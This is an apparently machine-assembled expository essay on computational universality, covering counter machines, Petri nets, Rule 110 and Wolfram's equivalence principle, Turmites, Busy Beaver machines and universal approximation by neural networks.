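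Minsky's two-counter machine starts with $2^n$ instead of the plain input $n$ and, if the answer is $m$, finishes with $2^m$. Minsky wrote that he could see no way to recover the plain answer. In 1970 Richard Schroeppel proved that coding the input is unavoidable, because no two-counter machine can start with $n$ and produce $2^n$. Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel (1972) report this result in *HAKMEM*, a collection of programming and mathematical notes from MIT. However, a two-counter machine that starts with $2^n$ can produce $2^{2^n}$.

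The obvious way to calculate $2^n$ is to start from 1 and double it $n$ times. This takes three counters, one for the growing power, one for the number of doublings left and one spare. A two-counter machine would have to combine the first two numbers in a single counter, but to encode $n$ that way it would first have to calculate a power such as $2^n$, which is the original problem.

A rough argument shows why cleverer methods fail too. A two-counter machine works by transferring the contents of one counter to the other, multiplying by a fixed fraction and adding a fixed amount as it does so. It can choose its next transfer only by checking a remainder, such as whether the number is odd. Take an input $n$ for which the machine finishes, and add a number $L$ that leaves all the relevant remainders unchanged. The machine makes the same transfers, so each further $L$ raises the output by the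 same amount. Powers of two don't grow by equal amounts, so the output cannot be $2^n$. A full proof must also deal with counters that run low, where the machine can behave differently.

A machine with three counters can compute every computable function of one number from a plain input $n$. It converts $n$ to $2^n$ by repeated doubling, runs Minsky's simulation on two of the counters, and converts the result back by halving it repeatedly and counting the halvings.

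Whether the jump comes with the second counter or the third depends on the encoding, but the second seems the better answer. Calculating $2^n$ is simple and always finishes, so the encoder is not doing the computation that the machine is supposed to do, and the halting problem for two-counter machines is undecidable. Delvenne and colleagues' definition, which needs no encoder, also agrees with the classical one for counter machines. However, according to *A boundary between universality and non-universality in spiking neural P systems* (2009), universal machines with three or more counters can receive a program and its input as separate numbers, while all the methods then known for two counters combined them into one.

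Mathematicians mostly use two-counter machines to prove that other problems are undecidable. *Mortality Is Undecidable for $2 \times 2$ Integer Matrices* (2026), for instance, uses one to argue that no algorithm can always tell whether repeatedly multiplying matrices from a given finite set can produce the zero matrix.

### Petri nets

Counter machines depend on zero tests, which Petri nets lack. A Petri net models a system in which many things happen at once, such as a chemical reaction or a group of programs running together. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move, create or destroy tokens. A transition that assembles bicycles might remove one frame and two wheels and add one bicycle. It can occur whenever those parts are present, but no transition can require a place to be empty. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (2018) describes Petri nets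 as similar to counter machines, except that they have no zero tests and, when several transitions are possible, any of them may occur.

The main question about a Petri net is reachability, or whether some sequence of transitions leads from one given arrangement of tokens to another. The equivalent question for two-counter machines is undecidable because it includes the halting problem. Ernst Mayr found an algorithm that decides reachability for Petri nets in 1981, as *Quantum Techniques for Stochastic Mechanics* (2012) recounts, so Petri nets are sub-universal.

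Petri nets fall just short of universality. In *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021), Jérôme Leroux proved that no program can solve their reachability problem if the number of repeats of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski independently proved a matching result in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021). "Ackermann-complete" means that reachability is as hard as any problem solvable in a time set by the Ackermann function. Each time its input grows by one, this function moves up a level, from addition to multiplication, then to powers, then to towers of powers. In one version, its first two values are 1 and 4, and the third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s.

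Reachability is this hard because a Petri net can imitate a limited number of zero tests. Suppose a counter $x$ has to be zero at three moments in a run. Czerwiński and Orlikowski add one "controlling counter" to check all three. While three tests remain, every change to $x$ changes the controlling counter by three times as much. After the first test the factor is two, and after the second it is one. At the end, the controlling counter equals the sum of the three values that $x$ had at the tests. None of them can be negative, so the sum is zero only if all three were zero. The target state in the reachability problem has the controlling counter at zero, so a run that failed any test cannot reach it.

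With more elaborate versions of this technique, fairly small nets can simulate a counter machine up to a bound of Ackermann size, far beyond anything a physical computer could reach. But this works only if the number of tests is limited in advance, and a universal machine cannot have such a limit.

Removing the limit takes genuine zero tests on two places. According to the survey *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024), Klaus Reinhardt showed that reachability stays decidable if the net can test only one place for emptiness. With tests on two places, *Reachability in Two-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems with States* (2020) notes, the net can directly simulate a two-counter machine, so reachability becomes undecidable. The second test makes the problem as hard as the halting problem, skipping the intermediate levels of undecidability that logicians have shown to exist.

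Universality requires two zero tests that the machine can use independently, so adding more tests is not always enough. Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota (2025), in *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests*, studied nets that can test whether the first counter is zero, whether the first two are both zero, and so on, but cannot test the second by itself. Reachability in these nets is still decidable, with an Ackermann-sized upper bound on the time it takes.

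Petri nets thus partly support Deutsch's picture. A net becomes universal in a single small step, when it gains a second independent test. But that step starts from a system that is already extremely powerful, rather than from something like an adding machine.

### Universal machines with limited time

Once a counter machine has three counters, adding more mainly saves time. *Real time counter machines* proves that $m+1$ counters can generate some sequences faster than $m$ counters can. Multiplying with one fewer counter can take much more ingenuity. Schroeppel found a four-counter machine that multiplies two numbers in quadratic time, and posed the same task for three counters as a hard problem. His solution used an exponential encoding of the numbers. Petersen (2015) showed much later, in *Efficient Computation by Three Counter Machines*, that three counters can multiply in polynomial time.

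The time hierarchy theorem specifies how much extra time is enough for Turing machines to answer more questions. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965. Let $f(n)$ and $g(n)$ be limits on the number of steps a machine may take on an input of length $n$. If $g(n)$ grows faster than $f(n) \log f(n)$ and is easy to calculate, then machines with the limit $g$ can answer some yes-or-no questions that no machine with the limit $f$ can.

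The proof adapts the one for the halting problem. This time D runs the other program on that program's own text for at most $g(n)$ steps and reverses its answer. Since simulation adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time, D can finish simulating any program that runs within the limit $f$ once the input is long enough. Adding unused lines to a program makes its text as long as necessary. D therefore gives a different answer from each such program on at least one input, so none of them can solve the same problem as D.

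Machines allowed $n^3$ steps can answer more questions than machines allowed $n^2$. There is another level between any two exponents, so machines allowed $n^{2.5}$ steps fall strictly between these two. A level, such as the machines that take at most some fixed multiple of $n^2$ steps, cannot contain its own universal machine. If it did, reversing the universal machine's answers would produce another machine at the same level that the universal machine could not imitate.

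## Cellular automata and Wolfram's equivalence principle

Researchers can study a Petri net or a counter machine by adding parts one at a time. With cellular automata, they can instead list and run every rule of a given size and ask how many are universal. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began doing this with the simplest rules in the early 1980s. This work led him to the strongest general version of the claim that almost no systems are intermediate between simple and universal.

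### The 256 elementary rules

An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are therefore 256 rules, one for each function of three inputs. A rule's number is its list of outputs read in binary. Rule 110 has this table, because 01101110 is binary for 110:

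| Pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the same rule in words. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Everything else stays the same. Starting from a single 1 with 0s everywhere else, the first steps are:

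| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

Between steps 2 and 3, the middle 1 of the group becomes 0 because it has a 1 on each side, and the group grows by one cell on the left.

Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by their typical behaviour. Zenil (2012), in *On the Dynamic Qualitative Behaviour of Universal Computation*, summarises the classes as ordered, periodic, random-looking and complex. Rule 110 belongs to the complex class, whose members produce small structures that travel across a regular background and collide.

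### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, published in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), holds that almost all processes that are "not obviously simple" amount to "computations of equivalent sophistication" (quoted in Sutner 2009, *Computational Processes and Incompleteness*). This is usually read to mean that a system that does anything more complicated than repeating or nesting a pattern is probably as powerful as a universal computer.

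Wolfram's principle goes further than Deutsch's thesis, which is about the last improvement to a design. It also covers natural processes and rules picked at random, and it puts nearly all of the complicated ones at the same level of sophistication. But it is vaguer, because the book defines neither a computational process nor sophistication, as Sutner points out, and "almost all" allows exceptions.

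Part of the evidence for the principle is that universality has repeatedly been found in simpler systems than people expected. In the 1940s John von Neumann designed a universal automaton on a two-dimensional grid whose cells had 29 possible states. According to *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019), people typically thought that universality needed a fairly complicated machine. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (2016) lists a series of simplifications from 1968 onwards, including John Conway's Game of Life, which has only two states per cell. Universal automata on a single row took longer to simplify. Wolfram Science, the online edition of Wolfram's book, mentions rules with 343 cases, enough for seven states and nearest neighbours, whereas Rule 110 has eight.

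### How Rule 110 computes

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal, and later asked a young assistant, Matthew Cook, to investigate. Wolfram Science's *Some Historical Notes* recounts that Cook soon became convinced that nobody would ever prove it, but Wolfram insisted that he keep trying. Cook found the main elements of a proof in 1994 and published the proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

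The proof relies on an intermediate system that Cook invented, the cyclic tag system. It works on a word made of the letters Y and N, and has a fixed list of further words called appendants. At each step it deletes the first letter of the word. If that letter was Y, it adds the current appendant to the end, and if it was N, it adds nothing. Either way it moves on to the next appendant, returning to the start of the list after the last. With the appendants YYY and N and the starting word Y, the word changes as follows:

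Y → YYY → YYN → YNYYY → NYYYN → YYYN

In the last step the deleted letter was N, so the system skipped YYY.

Cook showed that a cyclic tag system can simulate any Turing machine and that Rule 110 can simulate the cyclic tag system. The simulation uses gliders, which are patterns that keep their form as they cross Rule 110's repeating background. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, describe how the starting row arranges them:

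- In the middle, stationary gliders represent the current word, with its first letter on the right.
- From the right comes an endless stream of gliders that represent the list of appendants over and over. Each appendant follows a glider group called a leader, and the whole stream moves four cells to the left every 15 steps.
- From the left comes an endless supply of gliders called ossifiers.

When a leader hits the first letter of the word, the collision erases the letter. If the letter was N, the collision also changes the leader, which then wipes out the appendant behind it. If the letter was Y, the appendant turns into moving data, which pass through the rest of the word without disturbing it. On the far side they run into the ossifiers, and each group of four ossifiers turns one moving letter into a stationary one, so the appendant joins the end of the word.

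Most of the difficulty is in the timing. Gliders must meet at exactly the right phase, and the ossifiers must be far enough apart that they don't accidentally hit the word. Every appendant's length must also be a multiple of six, so Cook pads the appendants with extra Ns. Rule 110 never halts, so Cook's 2009 version signals a halt with a particular 14-cell sequence that appears if and only if the simulated Turing machine stops. Richard (2008) gave a second proof that avoids Cook's long combinatorial arguments.

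Cook's original simulation was exponentially slow because his tag systems could not record which letters were next to each other, so they had to store numbers as tallies. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a polynomial-time method in 2006. Neary (2008) used it to show that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that parallel processors cannot greatly speed up every such problem. If they are right, no general method can predict Rule 110 much faster than running it.

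Cotler and colleagues checked how much of the computing the encoder and decoder do. They found that both need only polynomial time and memory proportional to the length of the simulated tape, so the universal computation happens in Rule 110 itself. Without such limits on the encoder, even an automaton that only shifts its cells to the left could pass as universal, much like the tally machine described earlier, because the encoder could write out every future configuration in advance. They also found that one of Cook's leaders did not work when two empty appendants came in a row, and added another version of it.

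Cook's starting row is also infinite, but its two sides repeat fixed patterns, so they cannot contain the answer in advance. Researchers call a machine weakly universal if it needs an infinite, repeating background like this. Esolang's *Rule 110* notes that nobody knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a row with finitely many 1s.

### Turmites

One rule is weak evidence about rules in general. Turmites provide better support for Wolfram's principle, because mathematicians have classified a whole family of them.

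A Turmite is a marker that moves around a square grid of coloured cells. Its rule is a string such as RRL, which gives a right or left turn for each colour. At each step the Turmite turns according to the colour of its cell, changes the cell to the next colour in the cycle and moves one cell forward. Two rules are trivial for any number of colours, because a Turmite that always turns right or always turns left goes round the same four cells forever. Maldonado, Gajardo and colleagues proved in *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) that every other Turmite can simulate any Turing machine. With three colours, six of the eight rules are therefore universal.

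The proof works for all non-trivial rules at once, because each has some colour that means "right" just before one that means "left", and some colour that means "left" just before one that means "right". Maldonado and colleagues use these colours to lay out paths for the Turmite to follow and boxes that each store a 0 or a 1. When the Turmite enters a box to read it, it leaves by one of two exits, depending on the stored value. Boxes and paths are enough to build NAND gates, and an endless pattern of gates can simulate a Turing machine. As with Rule 110, the starting grid repeats everywhere except in a finite region.

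Every rule in this family is therefore either trivial or universal, as Wolfram's principle would suggest. But the reason is specific to Turmites. All the non-trivial rules contain the same useful components, and nobody has found anything similar for the elementary automata.

Among the 256 elementary rules, only Rule 110 and its three variants have been proved universal. The variants are rules 124, 137 and 193, which result from swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Counting each rule and its variants as one leaves 88 different rules, of which one is known to be universal. Many of the others are obviously simple, so the principle does not apply to them. Researchers suspect that Rule 54 is universal but have not proved it.

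Rule 30, which looks random, is a harder case. It shows no gliders that could carry a signal, and Zenil remarks that an encoder that could control it might have to be as sophisticated as a universal computer. Wolfram has suggested that such a rule could be universal and still be impossible to program. That makes the principle harder to test, because repeated failure to make a complicated system compute would not count against it.

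### The smallest Turing machines

Because a Turing machine needs few instructions to simulate Rule 110, the rule also led to very small universal machines, including one with two states and five symbols. Wolfram suspected that a machine with two states and three symbols, whose table has only six entries, was also universal. In 2007 his company offered $25,000 for a proof either way, and within months it awarded the prize to Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham.

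The award was controversial. Smith's machine starts on a tape filled with an infinite pattern that never repeats, and it has no way to halt. Martin Davis, a logician on the prize committee, wrote that as far as he knew no member had vouched for the proof. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist, objected that similar reasoning would make a linear bounded automaton universal, which is impossible. Smith replied that somebody would have to keep restarting a linear bounded automaton by hand, whereas his construction restarts the machine automatically. He also argued that the process that writes the infinite pattern is not universal, so the universality cannot come from the pattern. His proof appeared in 2020 in *Complex Systems*, Wolfram's own journal.

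The disagreement is largely about which encodings to allow. The known universal machines that use an ordinary tape, blank apart from a finite input, are larger. One by Yurii Rogozhin has four states and six symbols. No machine with two states and two symbols can be universal, and many sizes in between remain unclassified.

### Differences among universal automata

Cotler and colleagues show that universal cellular automata differ in what else they can do, although "equivalent sophistication" suggests that they are all on a par. They call an automaton *locally universal* if it can simulate a universal Turing machine within a bounded region that grows as the machine uses more tape. They call it *globally universal* if it can simulate every cell of any other automaton of the same dimension while keeping nearby cells near each other. Some reversible automata, which run equally well backwards,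 are locally universal but cannot simulate irreversible automata in this way.

Self-replication lies strictly between the two. Von Neumann's automaton contained a machine that could read a description of itself and build a copy, but some universal automata do not support self-replication. Cotler and colleagues constructed one whose cells can act as the heads of Turing machines. Each head marks the cells it leaves, and a head halts if it comes near another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. A single head can carry out any computation, but no head can pass information to another, so no active pattern can multiply without limit. Nobody knows whether Rule 110 supports self-replication.

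### Undecidable problems easier than halting

A more direct challenge to the principle comes from logic. In 1944 Emil Post asked whether any *recursively enumerable* problem is undecidable yet easier than the halting problem. A problem is recursively enumerable if a program can eventually confirm every "yes", though it may run forever when the answer is "no". The halting problem is one of these. One problem is at most as hard as another if an algorithm could solve it given correct answers to the other, and two problems have the same *degree* if each is at most as hard as the other. Cholak, Downey and Harrington (2007) explain in *The Complexity of Orbits of Computably Enumerable Sets* that Post's question arose because all undecidability proofs at the time encoded the halting problem so faithfully that every recursively enumerable problem seemed to be either decidable or as hard as halting.

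Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently found intermediate degrees in the 1950s. Their method adds numbers step by step to two sets, A and B, so that free access to either set is not enough to decide membership of the other. Every program must therefore fail to decide A with access to B, and fail to decide B with access to A. To make a program fail on A, the construction does the following:

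1. It picks a number $x$ that is not yet in A.
2. It runs the program with access to B as it stands and waits for the answer that $x$ is not in A. If this answer never comes, the program has failed, because $x$ stays out of A.
3. If the answer does come, it puts $x$ into A, which makes the answer wrong. It also freezes the part of B that the program consulted, so that the answer cannot change later.

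Freezing part of B may interfere with making another program fail, so the construction ranks these requirements by priority. When a higher requirement overrides a freeze made for a lower one, the lower one starts again with a new $x$. Each requirement has only finitely many above it, so it restarts only finitely often, and every program eventually fails.

A is undecidable because even answers to B would not settle it. A is also strictly easier than the halting problem, because answers to the halting problem would settle B and answers to A would not. Gerald Sacks later proved that whenever one recursively enumerable degree is harder than another, a third lies between them, so there are infinitely many levels of difficulty below the halting problem.

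Klaus Sutner extended these levels to cellular automata, starting with Sutner (2002). He studied reachability, the problem of whether one given row ever turns into another. For every recursively enumerable degree, some automaton on a single row has a reachability problem of exactly that degree, and the automaton can be reversible. It simulates a Turing machine that confirms membership in a set of that degree. Many rows do not correspond to any stage of a proper computation and could make the problem harder than intended, so Sutner makes the Turing machine restart itself.

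A related question, confluence, is whether two starting rows ever lead to the same row. Sutner can choose the degree of confluence separately from that of reachability. One of these questions can therefore be decidable for an automaton while the other is as hard as the halting problem, which makes it difficult to assign the automaton a single level of sophistication.

### Natural and artificial examples

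Defenders of the principle can reply that these examples are artificial. As Sutner reports, Martin Davis observed that nobody had shown that any problem mathematicians had already studied and named has an intermediate degree. William Boone had shown how to construct a group (a set of elements with a rule for combining them) whose word problem has any chosen recursively enumerable degree. The word problem asks whether two expressions stand for the same element. But getting an intermediate degree this way requires starting from a set like Friedberg and Muchnik's.

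The lack of natural intermediate problems is evidence for Wolfram, but it may partly reflect how mathematicians work. The standard way to prove a problem undecidable is to encode the halting problem in it, which also proves that it is at least as hard as halting. A natural intermediate problem would need another kind of proof, so mathematicians could have encountered one without recognising it. Petri nets are also hard to reconcile with Wolfram's principle. Scientists use them to model ordinary processes, and their reachability problem is extremely hard but decidable.

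Wolfram also replies by distinguishing a set from the process that produces it. The construction of an intermediate set runs universal machines at every stage, so the process as a whole may be as powerful as a universal computer. Robert Soare showed that Friedberg and Muchnik's sets A and B are together as hard as the halting problem, although neither is by itself.

Sutner made this reply precise. In his definition, a process applies one simple rule repeatedly to a starting word, and an observer with a fixed amount of memory reads information off each result. The process is intermediate if some observer can extract an undecidable set from it but none can extract a set as hard as the halting problem. The observer has to be weak, since a strong one could ignore the process and do the computing itself. Sutner examined the simplest standard construction of an intermediate set. The construction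 also builds an auxiliary set, and the two sets together are as hard as the halting problem, so the process is not intermediate if an observer can see both. This supports Wolfram for that construction, but it does not show that intermediate processes are impossible.

Complexity theory has a similar gap. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete. His proof takes an NP-complete problem and changes the answer to "no" for all inputs whose lengths fall in certain ranges. The unchanged ranges are long enough that every polynomial-time algorithm gives a wrong answer somewhere, while the changed ranges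 make the problem too easy to be NP-complete.

Ladner's problem is as artificial as Friedberg and Muchnik's sets, but factoring and graph isomorphism (whether two networks have the same structure) are natural candidates for intermediate problems, since nobody has proved either to be in P or NP-complete. In 2017, however, Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved that every constraint satisfaction problem with a fixed, finite set of values and allowed constraints is either in P or NP-complete. So, as with Turmites, a restricted family can lack the intermediate cases that exist in the wider class.

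### Machines that nobody can classify

Busy Beaver machines show how hard it can be to classify a particular system. The Busy Beaver value for $n$ states is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with $n$ states and two symbols takes before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Asymptotic Intrinsic Universality and Reprogrammability by Behavioural Emulation* (Zenil and Riedel, 2016) gives the number of Turing machines with $n$ states and two symbols as $(4n+2)^{2n}$, which is about 27 trillion for five states. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that this is the fifth value by showing that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts, and a computer checked the proof.

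The record machine in effect applies one rule repeatedly to a number. It replaces $3k$ with $5k+6$ and $3k+1$ with $5k+9$, and it halts on any number of the form $3k+2$. From a blank tape it starts at 0, goes to 6, 16, 34 and so on, and halts at 12,284. Nobody has proved that it would halt from every other starting number, so mathematicians don't know what the machine can do in general.

For six-state machines, the halting problem is unsolved even when the tape starts blank. One such machine, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it. The sixth Busy Beaver value will remain unknown until somebody does.

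Zenil and Riedel conjecture that all Busy Beaver machines with more than two states are universal. They tested a few by replacing each symbol with a short block of symbols and checking whether the output matched that of another machine. The Busy Beavers could imitate more machines than randomly chosen ones of the same size could. This suggests versatility, but a machine could imitate many others without being universal.

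No general method can decide whether an arbitrary cellular automaton is universal. Sutner notes that this problem is several levels harder than the halting problem, so even having the answers to every halting question would not be enough to solve it.

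## Feed-forward networks and universal approximation

Counter machines and cellular automata work on discrete symbols, and a universal one imitates other systems exactly. Neural networks work on continuous quantities, so their best-known form of universality concerns approximation instead. A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results together with an adjustable constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function called the activation. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. With one hidden layer of $N$ units, a network computes

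$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\sigma$ is the activation, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias of unit $j$, and $a_j$ is the weight of that unit in the output.

A single unit with no hidden layer can only divide its inputs with a straight line, or the equivalent in higher dimensions. It cannot compute XOR, because the inputs 01 and 10 are opposite corners of a square and no line separates them from 00 and 11. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, describe the usual remedy, which is to add a hidden layer with an OR unit and a NAND unit and combine their outputs in a final AND unit. One hidden layer is enough for far more than XOR. With unlimited units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate anything that a deeper network can. By this measure, the first hidden layer brings a jump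 of the kind Deutsch describes. But a feed-forward network, like a circuit, has a fixed number of inputs and always finishes, so it is not Turing-complete.

### The theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied sigmoidal activations, which approach 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. The main theorem covers inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. For every continuous function $f$ of these inputs and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a number of units $N$ and a choice of weights and biases such that

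$$|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x$$

The error measure is the worst case, because the bound holds at every point.

$N$ is chosen after the function and the tolerance, and may depend on both. No single network approximates every function, and no fixed number of units is enough for all of them. So the family of networks is universal, whereas a universal Turing machine is a single machine. The closest parallel in computing is a universal set of logic gates, from which a designer builds a new circuit for each function.

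Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) independently proved a similar theorem in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. Their activation functions may jump, but must rise from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing, and the inputs may come from any closed and bounded region. They also covered discontinuous functions, for which the network may have large errors on a set of inputs with a small total probability. Cybenko assumed that networks could not approximate some function and derived a contradiction, so his proof does not show how to find the weights.

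### Building a curve from ramps

Ramps and bumps are easy to build from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the activation that many modern networks use. It outputs $R(z) = \max(0, z)$, so it is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. Two units make a ramp: if $b$ is greater than $a$, $R(x-a) - R(x-b)$ is zero up to $a$, rises until $b$ and then stays level. Subtracting an equal ramp that starts further to the right gives a bump with a flat top, which uses four units in total. If the flat top shrinks to a point, the two middle units merge, and three units make a triangle.

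A designer can approximate a curve by placing triangles at equal intervals, so that each one starts where the previous triangle peaks and ends where the next one peaks. The peak of each triangle lies on the curve. Between two neighboring peaks, one triangle falls while the other rises, so the network's output, which is their sum, is a straight line from one peak to the next.

Neighbouring triangles bend at the same places, so one unit for each bend is enough. For $x^2$ between 0 and 1, five units give

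$$G(x) = 0.2\,R(x) + 0.4\,[R(x-0.2) + R(x-0.4) + R(x-0.6) + R(x-0.8)]$$

At $x = 0.5$ this equals 0.26 instead of 0.25, and the error never exceeds 0.01 in the interval. Fifty units reduce the largest error to 0.0001. Units that jump straight from 0 to 1 are less efficient. Mukherjee and Talukdar's construction uses $C/\varepsilon$ of them for a curve whose slope never exceeds $C$. For $x^2$, that is 200 units for an error of 0.01 and 20,000 for 0.0001.

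The same method extends to several inputs, because each hidden unit acts on a weighted sum of them. Since $xy = \tfrac14[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2]$, a network can multiply two numbers by approximately squaring their sum and their difference. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) relies on the general version of this fact, which is that sums of one-variable functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, can approximate any continuous function.

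### Which activations are universal

Hornik (1991) extended the theorem to every continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation. Leshno and colleagues then showed that, with some technical limits on how irregular the activation may be, networks with one hidden layer are universal if and only if their activation is not a polynomial.

Polynomial activations fail because they limit the degree of the network's output, however many hidden units it has. If the activation is $z^2$, every hidden unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and a sum of quadratics is still at most quadratic. The closest that any quadratic comes to $x^3$ between −1 and 1 is $\tfrac34 x$, which is off by 0.25 at its worst points.

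Every other smooth activation works, because a network can use it to build powers of $x$. For a small number $h$,

$$\frac{\sigma(b+hx) - 2\sigma(b) + \sigma(b-hx)}{h^2} \approx \sigma''(b)\,x^2$$

Similar combinations give $x^3$, $x^4$ and so on, each multiplied by a higher derivative of the activation. If the activation is smooth and not a polynomial, each derivative is non-zero at some value of the bias, whereas a polynomial's derivatives are all zero beyond some order. A network with a smooth, non-polynomial activation can therefore approximate every power of $x$ and so every polynomial. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials of unlimited degree can approximate every continuous function on a bounded interval. Leshno and colleagues handle activations with corners or jumps by first smoothing them.

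This threshold is sharp. The activation $z^2$ is not universal, but $z^2 + 0.000001 \sin z$ is. However, to use the sine term, a network has to cancel the squares and multiply what remains by about a million. If the size of the weights is limited, adding the sine term makes little difference to what the network can do.

There are also infinitely many levels below the threshold, because a cubic activation covers more functions than a quadratic one, and so on. The threshold depends on fixing the number of layers. *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) lists a result by Patrick Kidger and Terry Lyons that every polynomial activation except a straight line is universal if the network can have any number of layers. This is because squaring a square gives a fourth power, and further layers give higher powers.

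Whether a network is universal can also depend on its biases. Leshno and colleagues point out that a network with a sine activation and no biases computes only odd functions, whose value at $-x$ is the negative of their value at $x$, so it cannot approximate a cosine. With biases it can, because a cosine is a shifted sine.

### The minimum width

The original theorem fixes the number of layers and lets the number of units in a layer grow. Researchers later asked how wide the layers must be if the network can have any number of them.

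A ReLU network with one input and one unit per layer can't produce a bump. Each layer preserves the order of its inputs, reverses it or flattens part of it, so the output can only rise or only fall. With two inputs and two units per layer, a network with a strictly increasing activation can't output 0 at the centre of a ring and 1 on the ring itself. Its layers can stretch, bend or flatten the plane, but they can't move the centre outside the ring. The output unit separates points with a straight line, and no straight line has the centre on one side and the whole ring on the other. A third unit lets the network lift the centre out of the ring's plane, so that a flat plane can separate it from the ring.

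*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) uses a topological argument to prove that a network with $d$ inputs, one output and a continuous activation that only rises or only falls needs a width of at least $d+1$ for universal approximation. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke showed in 2017 that this width is enough for ReLU networks.

This minimum is for worst-case error. It can change if the measure is total error, which allows large errors on a small enough part of the domain. For ReLU networks with $d_x$ inputs and $d_y$ outputs, Park and colleagues proved that the minimum width under total error is exactly the larger of $d_x + 1$ and $d_y$ when the inputs are unbounded. Kim, Min and Park (2023) found in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* that it is the largest of $d_x$, $d_y$ and 2 when each input lies between 0 and 1.

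| Inputs and outputs | Total error, unbounded inputs | Total error, inputs from 0 to 1 | Worst-case error, inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input, 2 outputs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 inputs, 1 output | 11 | 10 | 11 |

With more outputs, the minimum width for worst-case error can rise well above $d_x + 1$. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) proves that for ELU and SELU, two curved variants of ReLU, the larger of $2d_x + 1$ and $d_y$ is always enough. It also proves that this width is the minimum when there are exactly twice as many outputs as inputs.

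One unit of width can therefore separate universal from non-universal networks, but adding that unit may improve the approximation only modestly. With ten inputs and one output, layers of ten units can make the region of large errors as small as desired, and the eleventh unit is needed only to remove it completely. Improvement is also gradual below ten units. A first layer of seven units computes seven weighted sums of the inputs, so the network's output stays the same when the inputs change without changing any of those sums. Each further unit, up to the tenth, adds another sum.

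Park and colleagues reach the minimum width with a trick much like Minsky's packing of three counters into one number. The network keeps the first few binary digits of each input and joins them into a single codeword, so 0.10 and 0.11 become 0.1011. It converts this into a second codeword that holds the digits of all the outputs, then unpacks the second codeword. With a hundred inputs of eight digits each, the first codeword has 800 binary digits, far more than the 53 that a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds.

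### Networks on real computers

The classical theorems assume exact arithmetic. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $1 + 2^{-60}$ rounds to 1, so a computer evaluates $(1 + \delta - 1)/\delta$ as 0 instead of 1 when $\delta = 2^{-60}$. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) uses a similar example to explain why the theorems do not carry over to actual machines. The formula for building powers of $x$ has the same weakness because it divides a tiny difference by a tiny number.

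A network running on a computer has only finitely many possible inputs, so networks could conceivably reproduce any function exactly on all of them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, with most common activations, for any target function there is a network that outputs the correctly rounded value for every input between −1 and 1.

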